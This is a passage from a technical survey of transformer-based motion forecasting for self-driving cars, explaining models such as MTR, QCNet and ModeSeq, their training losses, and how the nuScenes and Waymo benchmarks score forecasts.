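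*Driving is a Game* later retrained LAformer, without its second stage, on 150,000 scenarios from another dataset to supply a planner with marginal forecasts.

### Whose coordinates?

All these models need a coordinate frame. LaneGCN puts the origin at the target's current position and points the x-axis in the direction of its latest movement. The junction then starts at (30, 0), whether the main road runs north or east. Without such a *target-centred* frame, the network would have to learn what a right turn looks like separately for each compass direction.

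The drawback is that every target needs its own version of the scene. To forecast twelve agents, the model converts and encodes the same lanes twelve times, and it must do so again at the next update because the targets have moved. Liu and colleagues measured about 115 milliseconds for twelve agents with LAformer and 215 with PGP. Both times exceed the 100 milliseconds between updates in a system that updates ten times a second.

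A *relative* frame avoids much of this work. *LMFormer* (Yadav, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) adopts it from QCNet, a forecaster published in 2023. Each lane segment gets its own frame, with the origin at its start and the x-axis along its length, so only its length needs recording. When two elements interact, the model represents their relative position as the distance and angle between them. If the target moves from 30 metres to 20 metres from the junction in a second, the lane segments and the relations between them don't change, so the model can reuse its encoding of the map and recompute only what involves moving agents.

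Neither frame removes the difference between left-hand and right-hand traffic, because no rotation turns a scene into its mirror image. nuScenes contains both, with left-hand traffic in Singapore and right-hand traffic in Boston. Yadav and colleagues therefore mirror the scene with probability one half during training.

### Adding connections, boundaries and road edges

LMFormer, Yadav and colleagues' model, also includes the connections that LAformer leaves out. It divides the lanes into segments about three metres long, and each segment attends only to those a car could reach from it by driving forwards. A2 would gather information from S, R, B and C, but not from D. Three rounds of this attention produce the encoded map. LAformer selects its lanes before it decodes the trajectories, while in LMFormer the modes attend to the lanes inside the decoder, so the weight on each lane can change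 as the model builds the forecast. Yadav and colleagues also train the intermediate decoder layers to produce usable trajectories, which the later layers refine.

The measured gain from the connections is small. On nuScenes's validation data, removing attention between lanes raised the average error with the best of five modes from 1.13 to 1.15 metres and the endpoint error from 2.13 to 2.19 metres. Because this removes all exchange between lanes, the comparison doesn't show whether following the edges works better than letting every lane attend to every other. Adding a second training dataset, made up of drone recordings of junctions, reduced the full model's average error by three centimetres, to 1.10 metres.

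Yadav and colleagues argue that attention to lanes makes the forecasts easier to explain, since the weights tend to be high on the lanes that matter for the target's future. One of their own examples counts against relying on the weights as explanations. At a junction that was not in the training data, the model put high weights on the right-turn lanes but produced no mode that turned right.

Centrelines leave out how wide a lane is and whether drivers may cross its markings. *LANet* (Rahman, Choi and Min, 2025) therefore adds lane boundaries and road edges. In the model, nearby map points first exchange information. The result then passes to the lanes, boundaries and crosswalks that the points belong to, and these attend to each other. The extra elements take more memory, so a small network scores each link between an agent and a map element and discards the weak ones.

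LANet's results on the Argoverse 2 test data are slightly better than QCNet's:

| Model | Average error, metres | Endpoint error, metres | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.651 | 1.290 | 16.4% |
| LANet | 0.647 | 1.276 | 16.0% |

The endpoint error was 1.4 centimetres lower than QCNet's, but Rahman and colleagues did not test their model without the boundaries, so the improvement may have another cause. Varying only their threshold for discarding links moved the endpoint error on the validation data between 1.265 and 1.300 metres, a range more than twice as large as the improvement. BANet, an earlier model that also uses lane boundaries, had an endpoint error of 1.38 metres on the test data. Boundaries may still help in particular situations, such as where a solid line forbids a lane change, but these averages cannot show it.

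### Drivers who leave their lane

PGP makes the strongest assumption about drivers, which is that they follow legal routes. Its graph has no route for a driver who moves into the oncoming lane to pass a parked van. The decoder outputs unconstrained coordinates, so it can predict a path away from the centreline, but it works from the lanes on the sampled route, which never include the oncoming lane.

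Liang and colleagues designed LaneGCN to use lanes in its forecasts without limiting the forecasts to particular paths. Older methods generated candidate paths only along lanes, so they could not represent rare, illegal manoeuvres that may be critical for safety. LaneGCN's edges still follow the traffic rules, so information about traffic spreads along legal routes.

LAformer's training labels assign the target to a lane segment at every moment, even when no segment describes its position. When a driver pulls into a car park, for example, the nearest segment may belong to the street the car has just left. Liu and colleagues also show scenes in which the model failed. In several of them, a car drove straight during the observed seconds and turned or changed lane late in the forecast period. The model missed the change because nothing in the car's track had indicated it. In one scene the model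 predicted the right manoeuvre but the wrong speed and heading. In another, a car was moving slowly in a dead end with no lane ahead of it, and some of the predicted paths went where no car could drive.

Yadav and colleagues suspect that LMFormer follows lanes too closely. Their comparison on the nuScenes test data includes CASPFormer, an earlier model by the same team that reads the scene as an image from above. A target counts as missed if every one of five modes strays more than two metres from the recorded path at some point:

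| Model | Average error, best of five, metres | Targets missed | Endpoint error, most probable mode, metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | 1.27 | 52% | 7.17 |
| LAformer | 1.19 | 48% | 6.95 |
| CASPFormer | 1.15 | 48% | 6.70 |
| LMFormer | 1.14 | 47% | 6.85 |

(The average error for PGP is slightly lower here than in its own paper.) LMFormer has the lowest average error, but CASPFormer's most probable mode ends closer to the true endpoint. Yadav and colleagues say this is because LMFormer's trajectories have to line up with the lanes, which real ones rarely do, and that the discrepancy shows most at the end of the path. They did not test this, and the two models differ in other ways. CASPFormer's scores do show that a network can match lane-based transformers on nuScenes without receiving the lanes as separate elements.

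## How neighbours enter and trajectories come out

The approaching car can take either of two routes on the lane map, and the braking vehicle and the cyclist affect when it can take each one. *Motion Transformer with Global Intention Localization and Local Movement Refinement* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes MTR, a forecaster that turns lanes and neighbours into the same kind of token, generates 64 candidate futures for one target and keeps six. MTR won Waymo's motion prediction challenge in 2022, and researchers still build on it.

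### Tokens and local attention

MTR uses a target-centred frame, so the junction starts at (30, 0) and a point ten metres into the side road is (30, −10). Each agent's track is a polyline with one point per time step. Each point holds the agent's position, size, heading, velocity and category, and a time-step marker. The map consists of the 768 polylines nearest the target, each up to about ten metres long.

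A small network processes every point separately. For each polyline, MTR then keeps the largest value of each feature across the points (max-pooling) and converts the result into a token of 256 numbers. The cyclist's last second of movement becomes one token, and so does each ten-metre piece of lane.

Six attention layers pass information between the tokens. In an ordinary transformer each token attends to all the others, but in MTR it attends only to the 16 nearest, counting agents and pieces of map together. The cyclist is right beside the target, so it is probably among the target's 16 nearest tokens, but the self-driving car, some 30 metres away in the side road, may not be. Because there are six layers, the car's information can still reach the target through the tokens in between.

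Shi and colleagues argue that local attention preserves relations between nearby elements, such as two parallel lanes, which matter for lane changes. It also saves memory, since attention between every pair of tokens did not fit on their hardware with all 768 map polylines. The number of nearby tokens each token attended to had little effect on the average error, which was 0.668 metres with 4, 0.670 with 16 and 0.673 with 64. The setting of 16 had the best mAP, Waymo's ranking score, which rewards high confidence in a candidate trajectory that matches the true one.

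### A rough forecast for every neighbour

The past tracks show that the vehicle ahead is braking, but the target's driver has to react to where that vehicle will be in two or three seconds. MTR therefore predicts a future for every agent before it forecasts the target's motion in detail. A small network takes each agent's token and outputs positions and velocities for the next eight seconds. MTR encodes these predicted paths in the same way as observed tracks and merges them into the agents' tokens. The braking vehicle's token might then include a stop just before the junction, and the cyclist's token might include a steady ride past the side road.

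This auxiliary forecast is crude. It gives each neighbour a single path, whose endpoint is off by 3.5 metres on average for vehicles and 6.4 metres for cyclists. All of the target's candidates use that same path, so the predicted ride is the same whether the target waits or turns right immediately, even though an immediate turn would force the cyclist to brake. Adding the auxiliary forecast still reduced the share of missed targets from 17.6% to 16.7%. *MTR++* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) goes further by letting the candidates of several targets exchange information while the model decodes them.

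### Sixty-four intention points

MTR starts from rough guesses about where the target might end up. Shi and colleagues obtained these guesses by applying k-means clustering to the endpoints of the recorded paths in the training data. This method assigns each endpoint to the nearest of 64 centres, moves each centre to the average of its endpoints, and repeats until the centres stop moving. The final centres are the *intention points*. Vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists each have their own set of 64.

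An intention point represents a speed as well as a direction. For vehicles, many points lie in a line straight ahead. In the junction scene, a point near (80, 0) represents going straight at the current speed, one near (55, 0) the same route after slowing down, and one near (30, −10) a right turn. Clustering puts more points where vehicles often end up. When Shi and colleagues used an even grid of 64 points instead, the endpoint error rose from 1.37 to 1.56 metres.

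MTR uses the same points in every scene, so one lies to the right even where there is no road to the right. According to *ControlMTR* (2024), many of these points fall off the road. ControlMTR instead places its points along lanes the target can legally reach. *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) generates new points for each scene and also tests a mixture of new and fixed ones.

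*LAMP* (Han, Jung and colleagues, 2026) replaces the endpoints with 64 typical path shapes and passes on only the 16 that best suit the reachable lanes. On Argoverse 2, LAMP scored 0.77 against MTR's 0.67 on a measure of whether candidates respect lane connections and traffic rules, but its endpoint error was higher, at 1.79 metres against 1.67. Fixed endpoints put some candidates in impossible places, but a model that discards candidates in advance may also discard the one closest to what the driver did.

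### Refining the candidates

MTR converts each intention point into a query, so the decoder develops 64 candidates at once. Take the candidate that starts from (30, −10). In each of the decoder's six layers, MTR does four things with it:

1. It lets the candidate's query exchange information with the other 63.
2. It lets the query attend to the tokens of all the agents, including the cyclist.
3. It selects the 128 pieces of map closest to the candidate's current path and lets the query attend to those.
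4. It computes a new path and a new score from the result.

In the first layer the candidate has no path yet, so MTR selects the map pieces closest to the intention point. If the first layer predicts a path that runs 15 metres into the side road, the second layer selects map pieces along that path, and the query searches the scene from the path's endpoint instead of the intention point. The intention point still identifies the candidate when it exchanges information with the other candidates.

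MTR re-selects lanes in this way but not agents. Every candidate has access to all agents, and the design doesn't require the right-turn candidate to give the cyclist a large weight.

*SHARP* omits repeated refinement on the grounds that it usually adds little accuracy and a lot of delay. MTR's figures partly support this. Increasing the number of decoder layers from three to six reduced the endpoint error by less than a centimetre, and increasing it to nine reduced the error by about another centimetre.

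### From 64 candidates to six

Like Wayformer, MTR gives each candidate an expected position (μx, μy) and a spread in each direction (σx, σy) for every future step. It adds a correlation ρ, which lets the region of likely positions lie at an angle. Together these define a Gaussian, or normal distribution, over positions. Each candidate k also has a probability p_k, and the 64 probabilities add up to one. MTR's forecast for step i is the weighted sum of the Gaussians, called a Gaussian mixture:

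P_i(o) = Σ_k p_k N_k,i(o)

Here N_k,i is candidate k's Gaussian at step i, and P_i(o) is the probability density at position o. MTR's benchmark submissions use the centres of these Gaussians as trajectories.

Waymo accepts only six trajectories per target. MTR takes the most probable candidate, deletes all others whose endpoints lie within 2.5 metres of that candidate's endpoint, and repeats this with the rest until it has six. This procedure, *non-maximum suppression*, removes near-duplicates but compares only endpoints. If there is a queue in the side road, right turns in front of and behind the cyclist may end in the same place. MTR would then delete one of them, although the difference matters a great deal to the cyclist. Shi and colleagues list the procedure as a limitation because a fixed rule can discard better candidates than it keeps.

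### The training loss

For each training example, MTR finds the intention point closest to the target's true endpoint. The candidate that belongs to this point, h, is the one that training corrects. Its loss at one future step is

L_G = −log N_h(true position) − log p_h

Let dx and dy be the differences between the true and expected positions. Without a constant that doesn't affect training, the loss becomes

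L_G = log σx + log σy + ½ log(1 − ρ²) + [(dx/σx)² + (dy/σy)² − 2ρ dx dy/(σx σy)] / [2(1 − ρ²)] − log p_h

The fraction penalises distance from the recorded path, and penalises it less if the predicted spread is wide. The first two terms penalise wide spreads, and the last penalises a low probability for candidate h. Suppose that p_h is 0.25, σy is 1, and both ρ and dy are zero. The loss then depends on the error and the spread along the road:

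| Error along the road | Loss with σx = 1 metre | Loss with σx = 2 metres |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| 2 metres | 3.39 | 2.58 |

A narrow spread gives a lower loss than a wide one when the forecast is exact, but a higher loss when the forecast is two metres out. Training therefore pushes the spread towards the size of the model's usual error.

MTR computes this loss for the output of every decoder layer and adds the loss of the auxiliary forecast:

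L_total = L_aux + Σ_j L_G(j)

L_aux measures the absolute differences between the agents' predicted and recorded futures. The sum covers the six decoder layers, and all the terms have equal weight.

### Correcting only the winner

Each training example lowers the probabilities of the 63 other candidates but doesn't correct their paths. This method, called *winner-takes-all* training, stopped Cui and colleagues' three modes from collapsing into one another. It doesn't always prevent duplicates, and its success depends heavily on how the model picks the winner.

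*EDA* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two rules for choosing the winning candidate. MTR uses *anchor-based matching*, which picks the candidate whose fixed starting point (its anchor) is closest to the truth. Scene Transformer and Wayformer use *prediction-based matching*, which picks the candidate whose predicted path is closest.

With prediction-based matching, candidates tend to gather around the most common outcome. Suppose that in scenes like the one at the junction, 70% of drivers go straight on at widely varying speeds, and 30% turn right and end up in much the same place. A model with five candidates can reduce its error most by spacing four of them along the main road and using one for the turn. The term −log p_h then trains each candidate's probability towards the share of scenes in which that candidate wins. If the four straight-on candidates win equally often, the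 probabilities become:

| Candidate | Probability |
|---|---|
| Each of the four straight-on candidates | 0.175 |
| The right turn | 0.30 |

The most probable candidate is now the right turn, although drivers go straight on more than twice as often. Its probability of 0.30 is correct as the chance that it will be the closest of the five candidates to the actual trajectory. A planner that uses these probabilities to rank manoeuvres will prepare for a right turn when the driver is more likely to go straight on.

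Near-duplicate candidates make the scores even worse. If two candidates almost coincide, tiny differences decide which is closer to the recorded path. Training raises one candidate's score in one scene and the other's in the next, so neither score can become high. A candidate that is rarely the closest can remain implausible, as in Konstantinidis and colleagues' joint model.

Fixed anchors avoid much of this because each candidate covers its own region. However, six regions are too few to cover everything a driver might do, so MTR needs 64 candidates and then cuts them down. Shi and colleagues also trained a version with six candidates, prediction-based matching and no cut. Its paths were more accurate, with an average error of 0.52 metres against 0.60, but its confidences were less useful, with an mAP of 0.32 against 0.42. The number of candidates doesn't explain the whole gap in confidence,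 since anchor-based matching also ranked candidates better when both versions had 64.

### Anchors that move

EDA, the model by Lin and colleagues, keeps MTR's network but changes how training picks the winning candidate. Fixed anchors discourage large corrections because the right-turn candidate wins whenever (30, −10) is the anchor nearest the true endpoint, so a path that ends far from this point usually has a high loss when it wins. EDA therefore lets the anchors move. The first two decoder layers use the intention points as anchors, the next two use the paths from layer two, and the last two use the paths from layer four. If the side road bends away, the right-turn anchor can move along the bend, and training then uses its new position to pick the winner in later layers.

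The more often the anchors move, the more the method resembles prediction-based matching, and the duplicates return. EDA deals with them before it picks the winner. Among anchors that lie close together, it keeps the one with the highest score and ignores the rest, which then count neither as right nor as wrong. The effect shows in the ranking score (mAP) on Waymo's validation data:

| Times the anchors move | Duplicates kept in training | Duplicates ignored in training |
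|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.405 | – |
| 1 | 0.406 | 0.417 |
| 2 | 0.396 | 0.424 |
| 5 | 0.368 | 0.419 |

Moving the anchors often worsens the ranking if the duplicates are kept, but ignoring the duplicates more than offsets this. The share of missed targets fell from 13.6% with fixed anchors to 11.8% with two moves and duplicates ignored. The network is otherwise the same as MTR's and takes in the cyclist and the braking vehicle in the same way, so all of this improvement comes from the training rule.

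### Combining the inputs early or late

In Wayformer, Nayakanti and colleagues compared three ways of combining neighbours with the target's track, the roads and the traffic lights. In *late fusion*, each type of input has its own encoder, and only the decoder combines their outputs. In *early fusion*, a single encoder processes all the inputs together, so the cyclist's tokens can already contain information about the side road before decoding starts. *Hierarchical fusion* uses separate encoders followed by a shared one.

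Early fusion worked best in small models, and the choice made much less difference in large ones. Among models that ran in under 16 milliseconds, late fusion was the most accurate. Early fusion's main advantage is simplicity, since engineers don't have to decide how much of the network to devote to each kind of input.

Attention can take a lot of computation in Wayformer because the model keeps a separate token for each moment of an agent's track. Twenty agents with ten time steps each make 200 tokens, and full attention compares 200 × 200 = 40,000 pairs. *Factorised attention* first compares the moments within each track, which takes 20 × 10² = 2,000 comparisons, and then the agents at each moment, which takes 10 × 20² = 4,000. In Nayakanti and colleagues' tests, factorised attention improved accuracy for both early and late fusion but saved time only for late fusion. With early fusion,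 the model has to copy the static road map for every time step, which adds tokens.

Wayformer receives a fixed number of the agents closest to the target, which Nayakanti and colleagues describe as the agents that influence the target. Distance is only a rough guide to influence, since a parked van beside the target may matter less than a pedestrian about to step onto a crossing 40 metres ahead.

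### Relative positions

*Query-Centric Trajectory Prediction* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents QCNet, the source of the relative frame that LMFormer uses for lanes. QCNet also gives every agent its own frame at every past time step. It describes the relation between two elements with four numbers: their distance apart, the direction from one to the other, the difference in their headings, and the time between them. If the cyclist is three metres to the right of the target and heading the same way, the numbers might be 3 metres, −90°, 0° and 0 seconds. If the two keep pace for a second, the numbers stay the same.

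QCNet can therefore reuse its encodings of both the map and past moments. In a scene with 190 agents, this reduced encoding time from 82 to 13 milliseconds. QCNet passes information between agents within 50 metres of each other at every past moment, so the encoding can capture how the gap between the cyclist and the target has changed.

The first stage of QCNet's decoder uses no anchors. On Argoverse 2, it builds each six-second path in three two-second pieces, and its queries attend again to the target's history, the map and the neighbours before each piece. A neighbouring cyclist can therefore have a large attention weight for the first two seconds and a small one later. The second stage turns the paths into new queries, corrects them and assigns their scores.

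Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested what these parts contribute. When the first-stage queries drew only on the target's own encoded history, the endpoint error was 1.58 metres. It fell to 1.40 when they could also attend to the map and the neighbours. Adding the second stage for refinement lowered it to 1.27, a much larger gain than MTR's extra layers brought. Removing all information exchange within the encoder raised the final error only to 1.33 metres, because the decoder could still attend to everything in the scene.

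QCNet's winner is the candidate whose predicted path is closest to the recorded path. To train the scores, QCNet holds the predicted paths fixed and raises the probability that the whole mixture assigns to the recorded path. If two candidates lie close to that path, the loss rewards probability on both, although they still have to share it. MTR's loss rewards only the winner's score.

Q-EANet, published in 2024, models the influence of neighbours through learned queries, which Wayformer's decoder uses to produce its modes. Jost and colleagues group Q-EANet with MTR, EDA and LAformer. In all four, the interaction layers combine the neighbours' encodings with those of the target and the lanes.

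### Decoding candidates in sequence

*ModeSeq* (2024) and its extended version by Zhou and colleagues mainly use QCNet's encoder and focus on avoiding duplicate trajectories. The model produces candidates one at a time, and the query for each new candidate attends first to those already produced and then to the scene. If the first candidate goes straight, the second can therefore turn right instead of repeating it.

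Access to earlier candidates would achieve little if training still rewarded duplicates, so Zhou and colleagues changed the choice of winner as well. Their rule, *Early-Match-Take-All*, corrects the earliest candidate that comes within a set distance of the recorded path. Suppose the distance is two metres and the target went straight on:

| Place in sequence | Candidate | Error, metres |
|---|---|---|
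| 1 | Straight on, braking now | 1.5 |
| 2 | Straight on, braking slightly later | 0.8 |
| 3 | Right turn | 30 |

Ordinary winner-takes-all training would correct candidate 2, the closest. Early-Match-Take-All instead corrects candidate 1, the first that comes close enough, and trains its score towards one and the other scores towards zero. It corrects candidate 2's path only in scenes where candidate 1 misses, so over many scenes candidate 2 moves towards futures that candidate 1 does not cover. If no candidate comes close enough, which happens often at the start of training, the method corrects the closest one.

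The change also makes the scores easier to learn. Candidate 1 no longer has to beat a near-twin by a few centimetres to count as right. An additional loss keeps the scores in order. For the winner's score c_h and the score c_k of a candidate that does not match the recording, it is

max(0, 0.1 − (c_h − c_k))

If the winning candidate scores 0.50 and another scores 0.45, the penalty is 0.05. It falls to zero once the winner's score is at least 0.1 higher. Between decoder layers, the model also sorts the candidates by score, so the most likely come first in the next layer.

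Producing candidates one by one takes time. Zhou and colleagues' parallel version computes them all at once, using a mask to set the attention weight on later candidates to zero. Candidate 3 can still depend on candidates 1 and 2, but they can't depend on candidate 3.

On Waymo's validation data, ModeSeq missed slightly fewer targets than QCNet and ranked its candidates slightly better, but its endpoint error was higher, at 1.07 metres compared with 1.02. ModeSeq's rule sometimes passes over the closest candidate, so some loss of precision is to be expected.

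### How training reveals which neighbours matter

All these training rules compare the target's forecast with the target's recorded path, so the neighbours affect the loss only through that forecast. Training increases the attention weight on the cyclist if a larger weight reduces the error. When changing the weight makes no difference to the error, the loss gives no signal to change it, whether or not the driver was watching the cyclist.

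MTR's auxiliary loss uses the neighbours' recorded futures to measure how well the model predicts where each neighbour goes. It applies equally to a nearby cyclist and one on the far side of the junction. LAformer's lane loss has a label for the correct lane segment at each moment, but there is no such label for a neighbour's influence, as Jost and colleagues point out, because a recording shows that a driver waited but not for whom.

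The model therefore has to infer how road users influence each other from patterns across many scenes, which can be ambiguous. Suppose that in most recordings of late right turns, a vehicle ahead was braking and a cyclist was riding alongside. A model that attends only to the braking vehicle would have about the same loss as one that attends only to the cyclist. Only scenes with a braking vehicle or a cyclist, but not both, can distinguish the two models, and the training data may contain few of them.

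Predicting several candidate trajectories further weakens the training signal for using neighbours. Suppose that right turns are late when a cyclist is alongside and immediate otherwise, and that each happens half the time. A model that doesn't use the cyclist can predict both turns with a probability of 0.5 each. One of the two paths will always be close to the truth, so the position loss is already low. The score term is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. A model that uses the cyclist could give the correct turn a probability of 0.95, which reduces the score term to about 0.05. If one training scene in a hundred is like this, using the cyclist lowers the average loss by only about 0.006.

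A neighbour can also reduce the error without influencing anyone. A row of parked cars shows where the kerb is, which helps the model predict the target's path if the map is incomplete. The loss does not separate this effect from a driver's reaction to another road user. BeTop's labels for crossing paths give the network more direct information, but the paths of the target and the cyclist may cross even if neither reacted to the other.

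## How forecasters are scored

Benchmarks score a forecast much as training does, by comparing it with the single recorded future. Benchmarks differ from one another in how close a candidate forecast must come to that future and in how much the model's confidence in it counts. These differences can change which model scores best.

### The two datasets

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) presents 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded by cars with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset covers about a hundred times as many hours of driving.

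| | nuScenes | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | Boston and Singapore | Six in the United States |
| Total driving time | 5.5 hours | 574 hours |
| Positions recorded per second | 2 | 10 |
| History given to the model | 2 seconds | 1 second |
| Length of forecast | 6 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Targets | Vehicles, except stationary ones | Up to eight vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists per scene |
| Candidates scored | Usually five, or only the most probable | Up to six |
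| Traffic-light states | No | Yes |

Ettinger and colleagues selected scenes from a far larger archive of Waymo's driving by searching for set conditions, such as two agents crossing the same point within a given time of each other. The searches found merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and encounters with pedestrians or cyclists. They cut overlapping nine-second windows from each 20-second recording, which gives 1.1 million examples according to *MotionLM*. The standard track favours targets that turn or change speed, while the interaction track requires a joint forecast of the two agents that matched the search. nuScenes has no such selection for interactions.

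Both maps contain lanes and crosswalks. Waymo's also includes speed bumps and the type of each lane marking, such as broken white or double yellow. According to research cited by Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, 71.7% of Waymo's raw traffic-light states are unknown or missing. This may be one reason why adding traffic-light data barely improved Ettinger and colleagues' network.

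A more detailed map might not help much. In *Beyond Features*, Demmler, Häringer and colleagues (2025) trained QCNet on their own recordings from Germany and California, with and without speed limits, stop lines and extra measurements of each agent as inputs. The endpoint error was 0.68 or 0.69 metres in every version.

### Distance to the closest candidate

The usual measure of accuracy is *minADE*, the minimum average displacement error. If y_t is the target's true position at step t and ŷ_k,t is candidate k's prediction, then

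minADE = min_k (1/T) Σ_t ‖ŷ_k,t − y_t‖

For each candidate, this averages the distance from the true path over all T steps, and the smallest average counts. *minFDE*, the minimum final displacement error, uses only the last step:

minFDE = min_k ‖ŷ_k,T − y_T‖

Suppose the approaching car goes straight on and slows behind the braking vehicle. Candidate A predicts this almost correctly. Candidate B has the car slow down too little, and the model prefers B. To keep the sums short, take only three moments:

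| Candidate | Error at 3 s | Error at 5 s | Error at 8 s | Average | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 m | 1.0 m | 1.8 m | 1.1 m | 0.3 |
| B | 1.0 m | 3.0 m | 6.2 m | 3.4 m | 0.7 |

minADE is 1.1 metres and minFDE is 1.8 metres, both from candidate A. Neither would change if A's confidence were 0.01. A planner that trusted the model's favourite would be working with an average error of 3.4 metres.

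The number of candidates, K, strongly affects the score for the same reason. Luo, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested Wayformer on nuScenes with both common settings of K. The average error was 2.47 metres for the most probable candidate and 1.14 metres for the best of five. Researchers therefore often include K in the name of the score, as in minADE₅.

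Waymo's interaction track applies the same formulas to whole joint candidates, averaging over both agents before taking the minimum, as joint training does.

### Hits and misses

The *miss rate* is the share of targets for which no candidate comes close enough. At every step, nuScenes applies the two-metre limit from Yadav and colleagues' comparison. Candidate A narrowly passes this test, and candidate B fails.

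Waymo instead checks the candidates at three, five and eight seconds, with separate limits for errors across and along the target's direction of travel. The limits grow with time, because later positions are harder to predict, and shrink for slow targets. For an initial speed v between 1.4 and 11 metres per second, the scaling factor is

0.5 + 0.5 × (v − 1.4) / (11 − 1.4)

Below that range the factor is 0.5, and above it the factor is 1. The approaching car starts at 10 metres per second, so its factor is about 0.95. The limits below are in metres, sideways and then lengthways:

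| Moment | 11 m/s or faster | Approaching car, 10 m/s | Slower than 1.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.0 and 2.0 | 0.95 and 1.90 | 0.5 and 1.0 |
| 5 seconds | 1.8 and 3.6 | 1.71 and 3.41 | 0.9 and 1.8 |
| 8 seconds | 3.0 and 6.0 | 2.84 and 5.69 | 1.5 and 3.0 |

Candidate B's errors all lie along the road, so B counts as correct at three and five seconds but not at eight. Candidate A is correct at all three times, so the target does not count as a miss.

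Limits this wide can let a dangerous mistake count as correct. Suppose the car waits one second for the cyclist and then drives into the side road at 5 metres per second. A forecast of the same turn without the wait puts the car about five metres too far along after eight seconds. Waymo's rules accept this position, although the predicted car would have cut across the cyclist's path.

The *overlap rate* may catch such a case. For each target, Waymo takes only the candidate with the highest confidence and checks whether its predicted box ever touches another agent that was visible when the forecast began. An overlap doesn't necessarily mean a crash, since a small error can make the boxes of people walking close together overlap. That may be why Zhou and colleagues report a rate of 26% for pedestrians and only 5% for vehicles with their ModeSeq ensemble.

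nuScenes results often include the *off-road rate*, the share of predicted trajectories that leave the drivable area. It counts every candidate, including those with low confidence. A path can stay on the road and still go down the wrong lane, so a low rate shows only that the model avoids the crudest errors.

### Scoring the confidences

Waymo ranks entries by whether the model gives its correct candidates the highest confidence. Under its *Motion Prediction* rules, Waymo first sorts the targets into eight buckets by the shape of their recorded paths. The buckets are stationary, straight, straight with a drift to the left, straight with a drift to the right, left turn, right turn, left U-turn and right U-turn. Within each bucket, the scoring program lists all candidates for all targets from highest to lowest confidence and works down the list. *Precision* is the share of candidates so far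 that are correct, and *recall* is the share of targets that have had a correct candidate so far.

In the example, at eight seconds, candidate B comes first and is wrong. Candidate A comes second and is right:

| Candidate | Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.7 | No | 0% | 0% |
| A | 0.3 | Yes | 50% | 100% |

*Average precision* is the area under the curve of precision against recall, after removing dips in the curve. Here it is 0.5. If the two confidences were swapped, it would be 1, while minADE, minFDE and the miss rate would stay the same. *Mean average precision* (mAP) is the mean over the eight buckets. Because every bucket has equal weight, a few U-turns can affect the score as much as thousands of straight drives.

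Only one candidate per target can count as correct, even if several are close enough. At three seconds both A and B match, so B is counted as correct. Ordinary mAP treats A as a false alarm, whereas *soft mAP* ignores it. This affects the score once the list contains other targets. Suppose a second target in the same bucket has a correct candidate with a confidence of 0.2, and its other candidates rank lower. With ordinary mAP, A ranks above this correct candidate as a false alarm and reduces the average precision to 0.83. With soft mAP, the average precision is 1.

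Because the candidates are pooled, a confidence of 0.7 should also mean the same thing in every scene. A model that ranks the candidates well for each target can still score badly if its confidence is too high in difficult scenes and too low in easy ones.

Ettinger and colleagues proposed mAP because adding candidates always improves minADE. In their tests with a recurrent network, minADE kept falling as the number of candidates rose, while mAP peaked at three candidates for three- and five-second forecasts and at six for eight-second forecasts. Zhou and colleagues trained ModeSeq with three candidates and with six. The three-candidate version missed 19.7% of targets and the six-candidate version missed 12.1%, but their soft mAP scores were close, at 0.451 and 0.456.

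A further measure, *negative log-likelihood* or NLL, uses the full probability distribution. If p_k is the probability of candidate k, and P_k,t is that candidate's distribution over positions at step t, then

NLL = −log Σ_k p_k Π_t P_k,t(y_t)

A lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) means that the model gave more probability to the path actually taken. For example, if we consider only the position along the road at eight seconds, and both candidates have a normal distribution with a spread of two metres, the NLL is 3.19. Swapping the candidates' confidences reduces it to 2.37.

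NLL penalises a model whose predicted spread is much too narrow or too wide. Unlike mAP, it has no fixed limit for counting a forecast as correct. It requires probabilities that add up to one, which Waymo's rules don't demand, and Waymo's leaderboards don't include it.

### Why the benchmarks' numbers don't compare

Luo and colleagues tested Wayformer on both datasets, training it separately on each. It appears to do twice as well on Waymo, although Waymo asks for a longer forecast:

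| Validation data | Candidates | Average error | Endpoint error | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6 | 0.54 m | 1.11 m | 11.9% |
| nuScenes | 5 | 1.14 m | 2.70 m | 54.2% |

Much of the difference between Waymo and nuScenes results comes from the scoring. Waymo averages its scores for forecasts of three, five and eight seconds, and two of those are shorter than the nuScenes forecasts. It then averages the results for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists equally, so pedestrians, who don't travel far, count as much as vehicles. The two benchmarks also define a miss very differently, as the example of candidate B at five seconds shows. Apart from scoring, nuScenes has far less driving data for training.

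Scores from the same dataset can be just as hard to compare. Ettinger and colleagues' network had an average error of 1.34 metres, and recent models have errors of about 0.55 metres. The older figure covers only vehicles and the full eight seconds, while the newer ones average over shorter forecasts and other types of agent. In 2024 Waymo also changed how it sorts paths into buckets, which shifted mAP slightly, but it left the older leaderboards unchanged. The interaction track ranked entries by mAP when *MotionLM* appeared in 2023, but by soft mAP in 2025.

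### Scores in 2024, 2025 and 2026

Zhou and colleagues' 2026 paper reports these results on the test data of Waymo's 2024 standard track. An *ensemble* combines the outputs of several trained models. Some entries use lidar measurements in addition to the tracks and the map.

| Entry | Type | Soft mAP | Average error | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR v3 | Ensemble with lidar | 0.4967 | 0.555 m | 11.0% |
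| ModeSeq | Ensemble | 0.4737 | 0.568 m | 12.0% |
| RMP | Ensemble | 0.4726 | 0.560 m | 11.1% |
| ModeSeq | Single model | 0.4487 | 0.530 m | 12.4% |

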